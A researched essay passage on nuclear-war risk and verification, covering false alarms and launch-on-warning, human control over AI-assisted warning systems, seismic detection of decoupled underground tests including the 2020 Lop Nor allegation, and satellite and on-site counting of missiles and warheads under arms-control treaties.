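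Sagan's last premise is that organisations learn poorly from near misses. Senior people find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators keep quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a Montana base rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently, and someone altered the evidence before investigators saw it. On 28 October 1962, a radar operator inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and NORAD heard that a missile was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after either incident, and in 1979 a simulated attack again appeared on live displays.

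### The reply, and the record

The main reply comes from researchers at Berkeley led by the political scientist Todd La Porte. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and two aircraft carriers, which all had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that such researchers think explain this, including leaders who put safety first, redundancy, constant training, and authority for the people closest to the danger. The events of June 1980 fit this explanation fairly well. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the machines' error and prevented any irrevocable step.

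According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, the Berkeley group chose organisations it already considered reliable. This makes it hard to tell whether the features it found made them reliable. Perrow also suspected the researchers of growing too close to the people they studied. But he and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which are a poor guide to normal operations. La Porte didn't think the two theories competed.

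Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the Berkeley researchers. Perrow's theory puts nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. The Berkeley researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert an aircraft if something went wrong. Leveson and colleagues argue that tight coupling is a design choice. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

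They also point out that the near misses Sagan collected could show either good luck or a robust system. The engineer Nancy Leveson takes the second view in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), arguing that conservative engineering has kept false alarms from leading to disaster.

Every known alarm was caught in time, but there have been few serious ones. Suppose there were ten, and each had a 5% chance of causing a mistaken launch. The chance of getting through all ten would be

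0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

So a very safe system would be expected to get through ten alarms without a war, but a dangerous one would also be quite likely to. The record does rule out a system in which a serious alarm usually leads to war. The thousands of routine detections that officers have dismissed are much better evidence, but only about easy cases. Few of the known alarms came at the height of a crisis, when they would have been most believable, and the Soviet record has many gaps.

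### Ending launch on warning

If tight coupling is a choice, governments can loosen it by giving leaders more time. The most direct way is to stop planning to launch on warning.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish two versions of launching before impact by the evidence required. The stricter version requires both satellites and radars to report an attack. The looser one accepts a report from either, which leaves more time to decide but lets through more false alarms. They assume in their model that the United States and Russia use the stricter version in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by Marsh, a US Navy officer, found accidental war not very probable under the stricter rule but significantly more likely under the looser one.

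A government can also wait for the first nuclear explosion before launching, and the Soviet Union planned to do so. Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. In peacetime, their forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After a credible alarm, the leadership could send a preliminary command that activated the launch system. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to retaliate.

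The William J. Perry Project, which campaigns to reduce nuclear danger, thinks the false alarm of 1983 would probably have led to a launch if Petrov had not doubted it. The procedure Podvig describes makes that unlikely, because Petrov's superiors would still have waited for explosions before launching, and there were none.

The case for waiting is that nobody can recall a launched missile. A government can also adopt this policy alone and reduce the risk of its own mistakes, whatever its rival does. The main objection is that the first warheads might destroy the missiles or kill the people who command them. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could quickly destroy much of the American network of ground sensors and command posts.

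The Soviet Union accepted this danger but tried to reduce it by building hardened silos, reserve command posts and rockets that could transmit launch orders. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. That may be enough to deter an attack, but not enough for a government that also wants to destroy its enemy's remaining missiles.

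Rivals may not believe a promise to wait. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States was sceptical. Since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks Russia may have added this provision to keep an attacker guessing, and that its actual procedures may not have changed much.

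### Lowering alert levels

A policy of waiting can change in a moment, so some people also want to build in a physical delay, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. Early Soviet missiles stood on duty without warheads. In *On the Brink*, Sagan argues that no reasonable goal for the American arsenal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. Longer preparation would give officers time to discover a fault, and would make an unauthorized launch harder.

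The usual objection to lowering alert levels is that both sides would rush to restore them in a crisis. Each would see the other preparing its missiles, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy rejected lower alert rates for missiles for this reason. The objection is strongest for missiles in silos and weaker for a country with submarines safe at sea, which doesn't need to hurry. American bombers have been off routine alert since 1991, so a lower alert level can last for decades.

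### Hotlines, launch notices and the centre that never opened

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in 1963 their governments set up a direct link. A government that receives a warning of attack can use a hotline to ask the other whether it has launched anything, but the other would probably deny a real attack too, so a denial alone is weak evidence. A hotline is more useful for explaining a stray missile or an odd test, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

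Advance notice of launches can prevent alarms over harmless rockets. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Giving notice takes little effort and reveals little, but it can't prevent false alarms caused by a faulty chip or reflected sunlight. It also fails if nobody passes the notice on, as happened in 1995.

The joint data centre would have gone further. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information from their warning systems. Around New Year 2000, when many people feared that the date change would disrupt computers, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch for launches. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent centre in Moscow. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, relations worsened, and the centre never opened.

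The centre would have been especially useful to Russia, whose satellites then had large gaps in their coverage. But Russian officers might not have believed the data in a crisis, because it would have come from the country they suspected of attacking. Years of accurate reports might have built some trust, but the two governments never shared data for that long. The temporary centre in Colorado had shown that the technology was not the obstacle.

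### AI and the promise of human control

Armed forces now want AI to help sort warning data. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. If AI filters out most false alarms, those that remain will be more believable, as in the crisis example above. Officers will also have less time to recognize a false alarm if AI speeds up the decision.

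The United States, Britain and France promised in a joint document in 2022 to keep humans in charge of decisions about using nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Saltini and Pan (2024) report in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*.

Russia's position is more ambiguous. It reportedly still has Perimeter, the Soviet system of command rockets. Soviet planners discussed letting Perimeter order a launch automatically, but Podvig found that it never operated that way. Russia is also developing an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

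Even the clearest promises of human control cover only the final decision. The Stanford researcher Herbert Lin points out that the phrase "human in the loop" often leaves open whether a human must also assess the warning data. In June 1980 officers could compare a suspicious display with direct sensor readings. An AI's assessment would be harder to question if nobody at NORAD could explain how the system reached it.

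Saltini and Pan want nuclear states to agree on a numerical limit instead, such as less than a one in 10 million chance of accidental launch per year. Analysts would trace each way the system could fail and multiply the probabilities along it. Suppose an AI invents an attack once in ten years, automatic checks miss one such error in 1,000, and officers miss one in 1,000 of the rest. The annual chance of a false attack report getting through is then

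0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1/10,000,000.

But if officers have come to trust the AI and miss half of the errors that reach them, the chance is 1 in 20,000. Nobody has good data on the share of errors officers would miss, and it may be highest in a crisis. Saltini and Pan concede that confident estimates may be impossible, but they think attempting them would at least show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, on the principle that no technology belongs there unless engineers can assure its safety.

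## Detecting underground nuclear tests with seismometers

A seismologist looking for a secret nuclear test faces a problem similar to that of an officer judging a missile warning, because many harmless events produce similar signals, but the seismologist can take weeks rather than minutes. Governments care about secret tests because a state can hardly trust a new type of warhead it has never exploded, and few will give up testing if they suspect that a rival hasn't. Explosions in the air, under water or in space are hard to hide, but rock can trap the radioactive debris from an underground test. Every known test since 1980 has been underground, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a 2012 review by the US National Research Council.

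### What a seismometer can establish

The Council divides monitoring into several tasks. Detection means noticing that something happened, and location means working out where. Identification means deciding whether it was an explosion, an earthquake or something else. If it was an explosion, analysts estimate its yield and look for evidence that it was nuclear. Seismic waves can't supply that evidence, because a chemical explosion of the same size shakes the ground in much the same way. A network can detect an event without being able to identify it, and many arguments over test bans come from confusing detection with identification.

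The ground is always moving slightly, so a detector has to pick signals out of background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the standard method, which compares the average motion over a short window with the average over a much longer one and declares a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. Arrays of seismometers detect weaker signals than single instruments can. A passing wave reaches each sensor at a predictable time, so analysts can align and add the recordings, which partly cancels the random noise. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by at most the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can at best detect signals a quarter as strong as one sensor can.

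Analysts normally locate a seismic event by comparing arrival times at several stations, but a single array can give a rougher estimate. Compressional waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second and shear waves at about 4.5, so from 720 kilometres away they arrive after roughly 90 and 160 seconds. The time between the two arrivals gives the distance, and the order in which the waves cross the array gives the direction. At that distance, a one-second error in timing the gap moves the estimate by about 10 kilometres, and a three-degree error in direction moves it by nearly 40.

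Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by comparing the sizes of the different seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves and, for larger events, stronger surface waves. Analysts also estimate depth, because a source 20 kilometres down is too deep to be a test. These methods work very well for large events, but the shear waves from a small one may be too weak to detect above the background noise.

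Yield comes from magnitude, a logarithmic measure of wave height in which one unit means a tenfold difference. A common formula for explosions in hard rock in geologically stable regions is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. One kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45, and 150 kilotons gives about 6.1. The formula is unforgiving in the other direction, because an error of only 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost two. It also assumes that the bomb was in close contact with the rock.

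### Muffling an explosion

A tester can weaken the seismic waves from an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy crushes and melts the surrounding rock. In a big enough cavity, it mostly raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls spring back. The decoupling factor measures how much weaker the waves become. Analysts usually divide the actual yield by this factor to get the apparent yield, so a 10-kiloton explosion with a factor of 70 would look like an ordinary test of about 150 tons.

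The figure of 70 comes from a single American test. In 1966 the United States exploded a 380-ton device, called Sterling, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. Calculations had predicted a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was about 72. The only larger test of the idea was a Soviet explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, Kazakhstan, in 1976. It achieved a factor of only 12 to 15 because the salt cavity, 74 metres across, was too small for the yield. Kitov writes that the cavity hid the explosion from observers outside the Soviet Union, but the National Research Council gives a more specific and more convincing account, listing recordings across Europe and Asia and as far away as Canada, with a magnitude of 4.06.

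Salt is the easiest material in which to make a large, deep cavity. Citing the Council's review, Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the expected reduction in seismic signal is smaller in hard rock, a factor of 20 to 40. Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. For a 10-kiloton explosion, the calculated factor falls from 70 for slow vibrations to about 15 at ten cycles a second. Stations within a few hundred kilometres can often record such frequencies, which is partly why monitoring improved as governments installed more stations.

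Digging the cavity is a further obstacle. Fully decoupling five kilotons in salt takes a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, some 900 metres down. The Council's seismologists concluded that, for the countries that worried the United States, decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons that reduced the seismic signal by factors of 50 to 100 were not credible. Much smaller tests are harder to rule out. Kitov suggests that a radius of about 20 metres might be enough for one kiloton. The necessary volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 200 tons would need a radius of only about 12 metres. A cavity of that size is an ordinary mining job, though gas could still leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

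### From 170 stations to three inspections

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be checked. They agreed that about 170 stations on land and ten on ships could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, provided that inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained events. But they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier. The United States set off several more that autumn, and the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. In January 1959, American negotiators announced that the proposed network could identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons. Then the physicist Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed that a country could hide a test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb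 in a large underground cavity. In theory, this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of around 300.

Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were looking for excuses. Some American officials did oppose any ban, but the technical difficulty was real. Seismology was a small academic field with mismatched instruments, and nobody knew how to tell small explosions from small earthquakes at a distance. The Pentagon responded with a research programme, Vela Uniform, which paid for about 120 standardised stations around the world and for the test that reduced Latter's factor of 300 to about 70. The programme was useful because it let scientists measure what the delegations had been arguing about.

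The research had not solved the problem by 1963, so a complete ban still depended on inspections. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year on its territory. The United States first wanted more but eventually would have accepted seven. If one of 100 unexplained events in a year were a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 3% chance of finding it with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Either number could deter cheating only if other evidence pointed the inspectors to the right place, and in that case three might do nearly as well as seven. The limits of detection technology made inspections necessary, but the disagreement over three or seven was political. Khrushchev feared spying, and Kennedy needed a treaty that two thirds of the Senate would accept.

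The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over verifying a ban on underground tests by leaving those tests out of the treaty of August 1963, which banned tests only where a state could detect violations with its own equipment. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race much, since both countries moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after signing.

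### Why Soviet tests looked too big

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The problem was now measuring the yield of explosions at the Soviet test site, which nobody doubted were nuclear. By the 1980s the Reagan administration was accusing the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection on a specialist website.

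The accusations depended on a formula that American seismologists had calibrated in Nevada. The mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the old, cold rock under the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan transmits them well. The same explosion therefore produced a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. If the difference was 0.35 of a unit, an analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield by a factor of

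10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9,

and a legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 440 kilotons. Many American seismologists pointed this out, but the correction itself was uncertain, and officials who distrusted Moscow could choose the version that implied cheating. One carefully measured explosion in Kazakhstan would have settled most of it. The two governments knew how to make such a measurement but had not agreed to let anyone do it.

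Private American scientists gained access to the area around the Soviet test site before their government did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and by July American seismologists were installing instruments there. They used existing technology. Mikhail Gorbachev had made this possible by suspending Soviet testing and seeking to persuade Washington to do the same. The recordings confirmed that the local rock transmitted seismic waves very efficiently. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, however, the scientists had to switch off their stations during the explosions.

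The governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. American specialists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The advancing shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield, which seismologists could compare with the seismic magnitude. The experiment supplied the missing calibration, but it could have happened a decade earlier if both governments had wanted it. The treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

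### The treaty of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and bans nuclear explosions of any size. To verify compliance, the negotiators designed the International Monitoring System. It will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 were certified by early 2026. It includes 50 primary seismic stations, which report continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. All member states receive the data.

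Under the treaty, the organisation in Vienna that runs the network detects and locates events, but member states identify what they were. This lets each government draw its own conclusions and add its own evidence. The United States has better coverage of the places it worries about through its national technical means, the satellites and other sensors that a state runs itself. But these are largely secret, so an accuser may have convincing evidence that it won't show anyone. The Council notes that this secrecy limits their use in diplomacy.

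In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two thirds it needed. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its own weapons. Both were serious technical arguments, but the vote also closely followed party lines, after little debate. The National Research Council reviewed the technical questions in 2002 and again in 2012. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), an American advocacy group, the second review found that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing and could monitor secret tests elsewhere. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) records a Heritage Foundation discussion at which sceptics disputed the review. Corden recounts that President George W. Bush had not asked the Senate to reconsider and that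 Barack Obama said he would. The Senate never held a second vote. The science had improved a great deal since 1999, which suggests that detection was no longer the main obstacle.

Nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, said in a Geneva speech that there were more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced ones since (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). He credited verification. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and the monitoring network still had only three certified stations in October 2000. The network did not cause those decisions, although it may have made them easier to keep.

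### A small tremor on 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others in the range of hundreds of tons. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling to hide its testing. The United States had voiced vaguer suspicions since 2019, but Liang describes this as its first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. (President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would restart "on an equal basis" with other countries.)

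The physical evidence came eleven days later. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nor, China's test site, about 450 miles away. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes Yeaw as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Putting the magnitude into the hard-rock formula gives

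*Y* = 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75) ≈ 0.0054 kilotons,

or about 5 tons. If China had decoupled the explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be roughly 100 to 200 tons.

These figures are approximate, since seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, estimated 3 to 15 tons without decoupling. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the event might correspond to tens of tons, or to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it took place in a cavity. The estimates may differ partly because of how magnitude grows with yield. In the Council's figures for decoupled explosions at Azgir, ten times the yield adds a full unit of magnitude rather than 0.75. With that slope, and the same magnitude of 4.45 for one kiloton, the event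 would be about 20 tons, or 400 to 800 tons if decoupled in rock.

The treaty organisation made two statements that seemed to conflict. On 6 February, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported that it had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 Greenwich time. Both were far below about 500 tons, the level at which the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear explosion, so the data could not establish their cause. Both statements can be true because the first covered only events that the network could identify as consistent with a test, but anyone reading it alone would probably have concluded that the instruments had recorded nothing. Floyd had also left himself open to criticism by promising,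 in a statement of October 2025, that the network would detect any nuclear weapon test anywhere on Earth.

The location doesn't fit the American account well. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that they are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. However, the positions are rough because they rely on a single station. NORSAR found a signal from the Lop Nor region at the right time but could not locate its source precisely. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

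Satellite images did not help much either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that a small test deep in a tunnel might leave nothing visible, and that China could have used another part of the site. They also suggest that Lop Nor suits decoupling because it lies by a salt lake. However, the National Research Council found no salt there thick enough for a decoupled test, and China's earlier underground tests were in granite and other rock, so the decoupling factors for hard rock are the right ones to use.

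Kitov went back to the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 to look for events that the routine analysis had missed. The method, waveform cross-correlation, searches for signals that match the shape of an earlier event from nearby, and it can find signals about a tenth as strong as the usual threshold. It turned up 30 small events in a wide area around Lop Nor, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry. The only event in the organisation's reviewed bulletin for the area that day came 80 minutes after the alleged test and was too strong to be it. (Rodgers and Bermudez discuss what is evidently the same event and place it about 200 kilometres from the test site.)

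None of this identifies a nuclear test, and analysts would still have to check the 30 automatic detections. Kitov's templates also came from a catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last announced test. Recordings of old nuclear explosions at the site might make better templates. Liang cites two experts at the Livermore laboratory who wrote in 2020 that such recordings might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less. The study does show that when the official bulletin lists no events, this is only weak evidence that no events this small occurred.

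The public evidence is consistent with either a small explosion or a small earthquake. No government has announced detecting radioactive debris. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell whether its confidence comes from better evidence or from a political decision to sound certain. If the charge were true, what China could learn would depend on the yield. According to Liang, the 2012 review judged that tests below 100 tons could help with warhead safety and simple low-yield designs, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could improve implosion weapons. China has announced only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, so it would learn more from each new one.

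### Rehearsing with chemical explosives

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its old test site in Nevada, mainly to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, will test its models against measurements from instruments including seismometers, sound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for chemicals and radioactive tracers (NNSA, 2026). The work is worthwhile because almost all data on decoupled nuclear explosions were already 25 to 50 years old in 2012, as the National Research Council complained that year. But the experiment can't reveal much about June 2020 unless some instrument recorded more than a faint tremor at the time.

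Such experiments can also look suspicious to other countries. Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield*, propose a way for a host to show that an explosion was only chemical. Nuclear fission releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and a chemical explosion releases none. They suggest placing a detector within 100 kilometres and watching for ten seconds. Suppose that a given amount of fission would produce three detections on average. The chance of seeing none would be

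e^(−3) ≈ 5%,

so an empty record would rule out that much fission with 95% confidence. Depending on the distance and the yield in question, the detector would need a mass of anything from a ton to tens of thousands of tons. It would have to be running beforehand, with the host's cooperation, so it could clear an honest state but would rarely catch a dishonest one.

### Inspectors waiting for nine ratifications

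The treaty's negotiators expected ambiguous events like the one at Lop Nor. Under the treaty, the United States could ask China for an explanation, directly or through the organisation, and could then request an on-site inspection. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council agreed, an international team would search the area for aftershocks, disturbed ground and leaking radioactive gases. States could also avoid some disputes by announcing in advance large chemical explosions, such as mining blasts above 300 tons.

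None of these procedures is available yet, because they take effect only when the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators drew up the list. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, which made the Lop Nor accusation, and China, which is accused, are therefore both helping to block the inspection that might settle the dispute.

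An inspection might have failed. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. Floyd's two locations are too far apart to fit in one search area, and the test site would have needed a separate request. Delay would also have reduced the chance of finding evidence, because the radioactive gases that provide the best evidence decay within weeks or months. The United States made its accusation public more than five years after the event.

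In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the organisers had planted evidence for one team to find, while other participants played the inspected state and the governments that had requested the inspection.

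## Counting missiles and warheads with satellites and inspections

Limits on missiles were easier to check than a ban on small underground nuclear tests, because a missile silo stays in one place for decades while a test is over in a moment. Warheads were harder to count than missiles, because a missile can look the same from outside whether it carries one warhead or several under its nose cone.

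Verification is how one country judges whether another is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) distinguishes it from monitoring, which only collects data. Analysts interpret the data, and political leaders then decide whether the activity breaks the treaty, often with incomplete evidence and ambiguous treaty language. If they find a breach, the next step is enforcement, in which the government decides whether to ask for an explanation, build up its own forces or leave the treaty.

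American governments have called a treaty effectively verifiable if they expected to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if they might miss smaller ones. By that standard, ten hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country with 1,500 of its own, but several hundred might.

### What Corona photographed

In the late 1950s American intelligence had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the country, and the flights over it stopped after Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Estimates of Soviet missile numbers therefore relied heavily on guesses about what Soviet factories could produce, and John F. Kennedy campaigned that year on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour.

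Photographs from Corona, a secret satellite programme of the CIA and the Air Force, showed that the missile gap didn't exist. The satellites dropped their film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule by its parachute. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The early cameras could resolve objects about 12 metres across, and the best later ones about 2 metres. This was enough to recognise the roads, fences and excavations of a launch site. The first Soviet intercontinental missiles were so big that they had to travel by rail, which meant analysts could search for them along the railway lines.

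In June 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, after studying more satellite film, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. Even with this better information, the Kennedy administration decided to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles.

### Limiting what satellites could see

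The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of land-based and submarine launchers. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so the negotiators limited things that satellites could count.

Silos suited this approach well. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that a Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging one leaves a heap of roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Missile submarines also suited it, because countries build them at a few well-known shipyards and eventually have to put them in the water.

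The freeze did not cover warheads. The United States was already replacing older Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three warheads, and it eventually deployed 550 of these. The same 550 silos could then launch 1,650 warheads instead of 550, but the closed silos would look the same in satellite photographs. Warheads were left out partly because of this verification problem and partly because the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and had little wish to give them up.

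SALT II, signed in 1979, partly solved the problem with a counting rule. If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as having multiple warheads. The other side could observe the flight tests, so it didn't need to look inside each missile. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but Morić and Korda write that both countries adhered to it until 1986.

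Counting missiles by satellite required leaving the satellites alone, so the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of monitoring or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The phrase first appeared in an arms control agreement in the ABM Treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk's *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010). It covers reconnaissance satellites, radars and electronic listening posts. Its vagueness was convenient because the United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, which left room for argument. When American crews put shelters over Minuteman silos during modification work, Soviet negotiators complained, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

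### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because even one missile is a violation. But the banned SS-20 had a stage that looked much like one in the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk in the Urals.

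The United States therefore stationed inspectors outside the Votkinsk factory for 13 years, an arrangement called portal monitoring. They measured and weighed what came out and could X-ray the missile canisters. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Each side also declared how many missiles it had and where they were, and the other side's inspectors visited the sites to check the declaration. Inspectors later made short-notice visits to look for anything that didn't match. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

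The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed the following month, extended inspections to long-range weapons. Each mobile missile now carried a unique serial number listed in a shared database. An inspector who found a missile without a listed number, or with one that belonged at another base, had evidence of cheating without counting the whole force.

START also gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a flight test. These include the missile's acceleration and when it releases each warhead, which the other side can use to work out how heavy a payload the missile can carry. START banned encryption of these signals, with a few exceptions, and required the two sides to exchange recordings.

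This mattered because START still assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, which could be badly out of date. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the treaty data for July 2009 attributed more than 5,900 deployed warheads to the United States, although the Pentagon said the country had fewer than 2,200. The rule could keep a country from exceeding its limit, but it gave a poor estimate of how many warheads the country had deployed.

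### Counting bumps under a cover

New START, which took effect in February 2011, counted the actual number of re-entry vehicles on each missile. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects one warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and a combined total of 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead because bombers normally had none aboard.

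Inspectors arrived at a base and picked a missile. The hosts removed the nose cone, either at the silo or after taking the missile's front section to another building. They then covered the re-entry vehicles to hide their design. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the declared number. If the hosts said an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

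Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at places such as storage sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) reported 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications by the spring of 2020. Together the two sides could make 36 inspections a year, or 324 in nine full years, so both used almost their entire quotas. The number of notifications passed 25,000 before Russia stopped sending them in 2023.

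A few visits can deter large-scale cheating but not small-scale cheating. Suppose a country has secretly added a warhead to 5% of its missiles, and inspectors check ten missiles at random in a year. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

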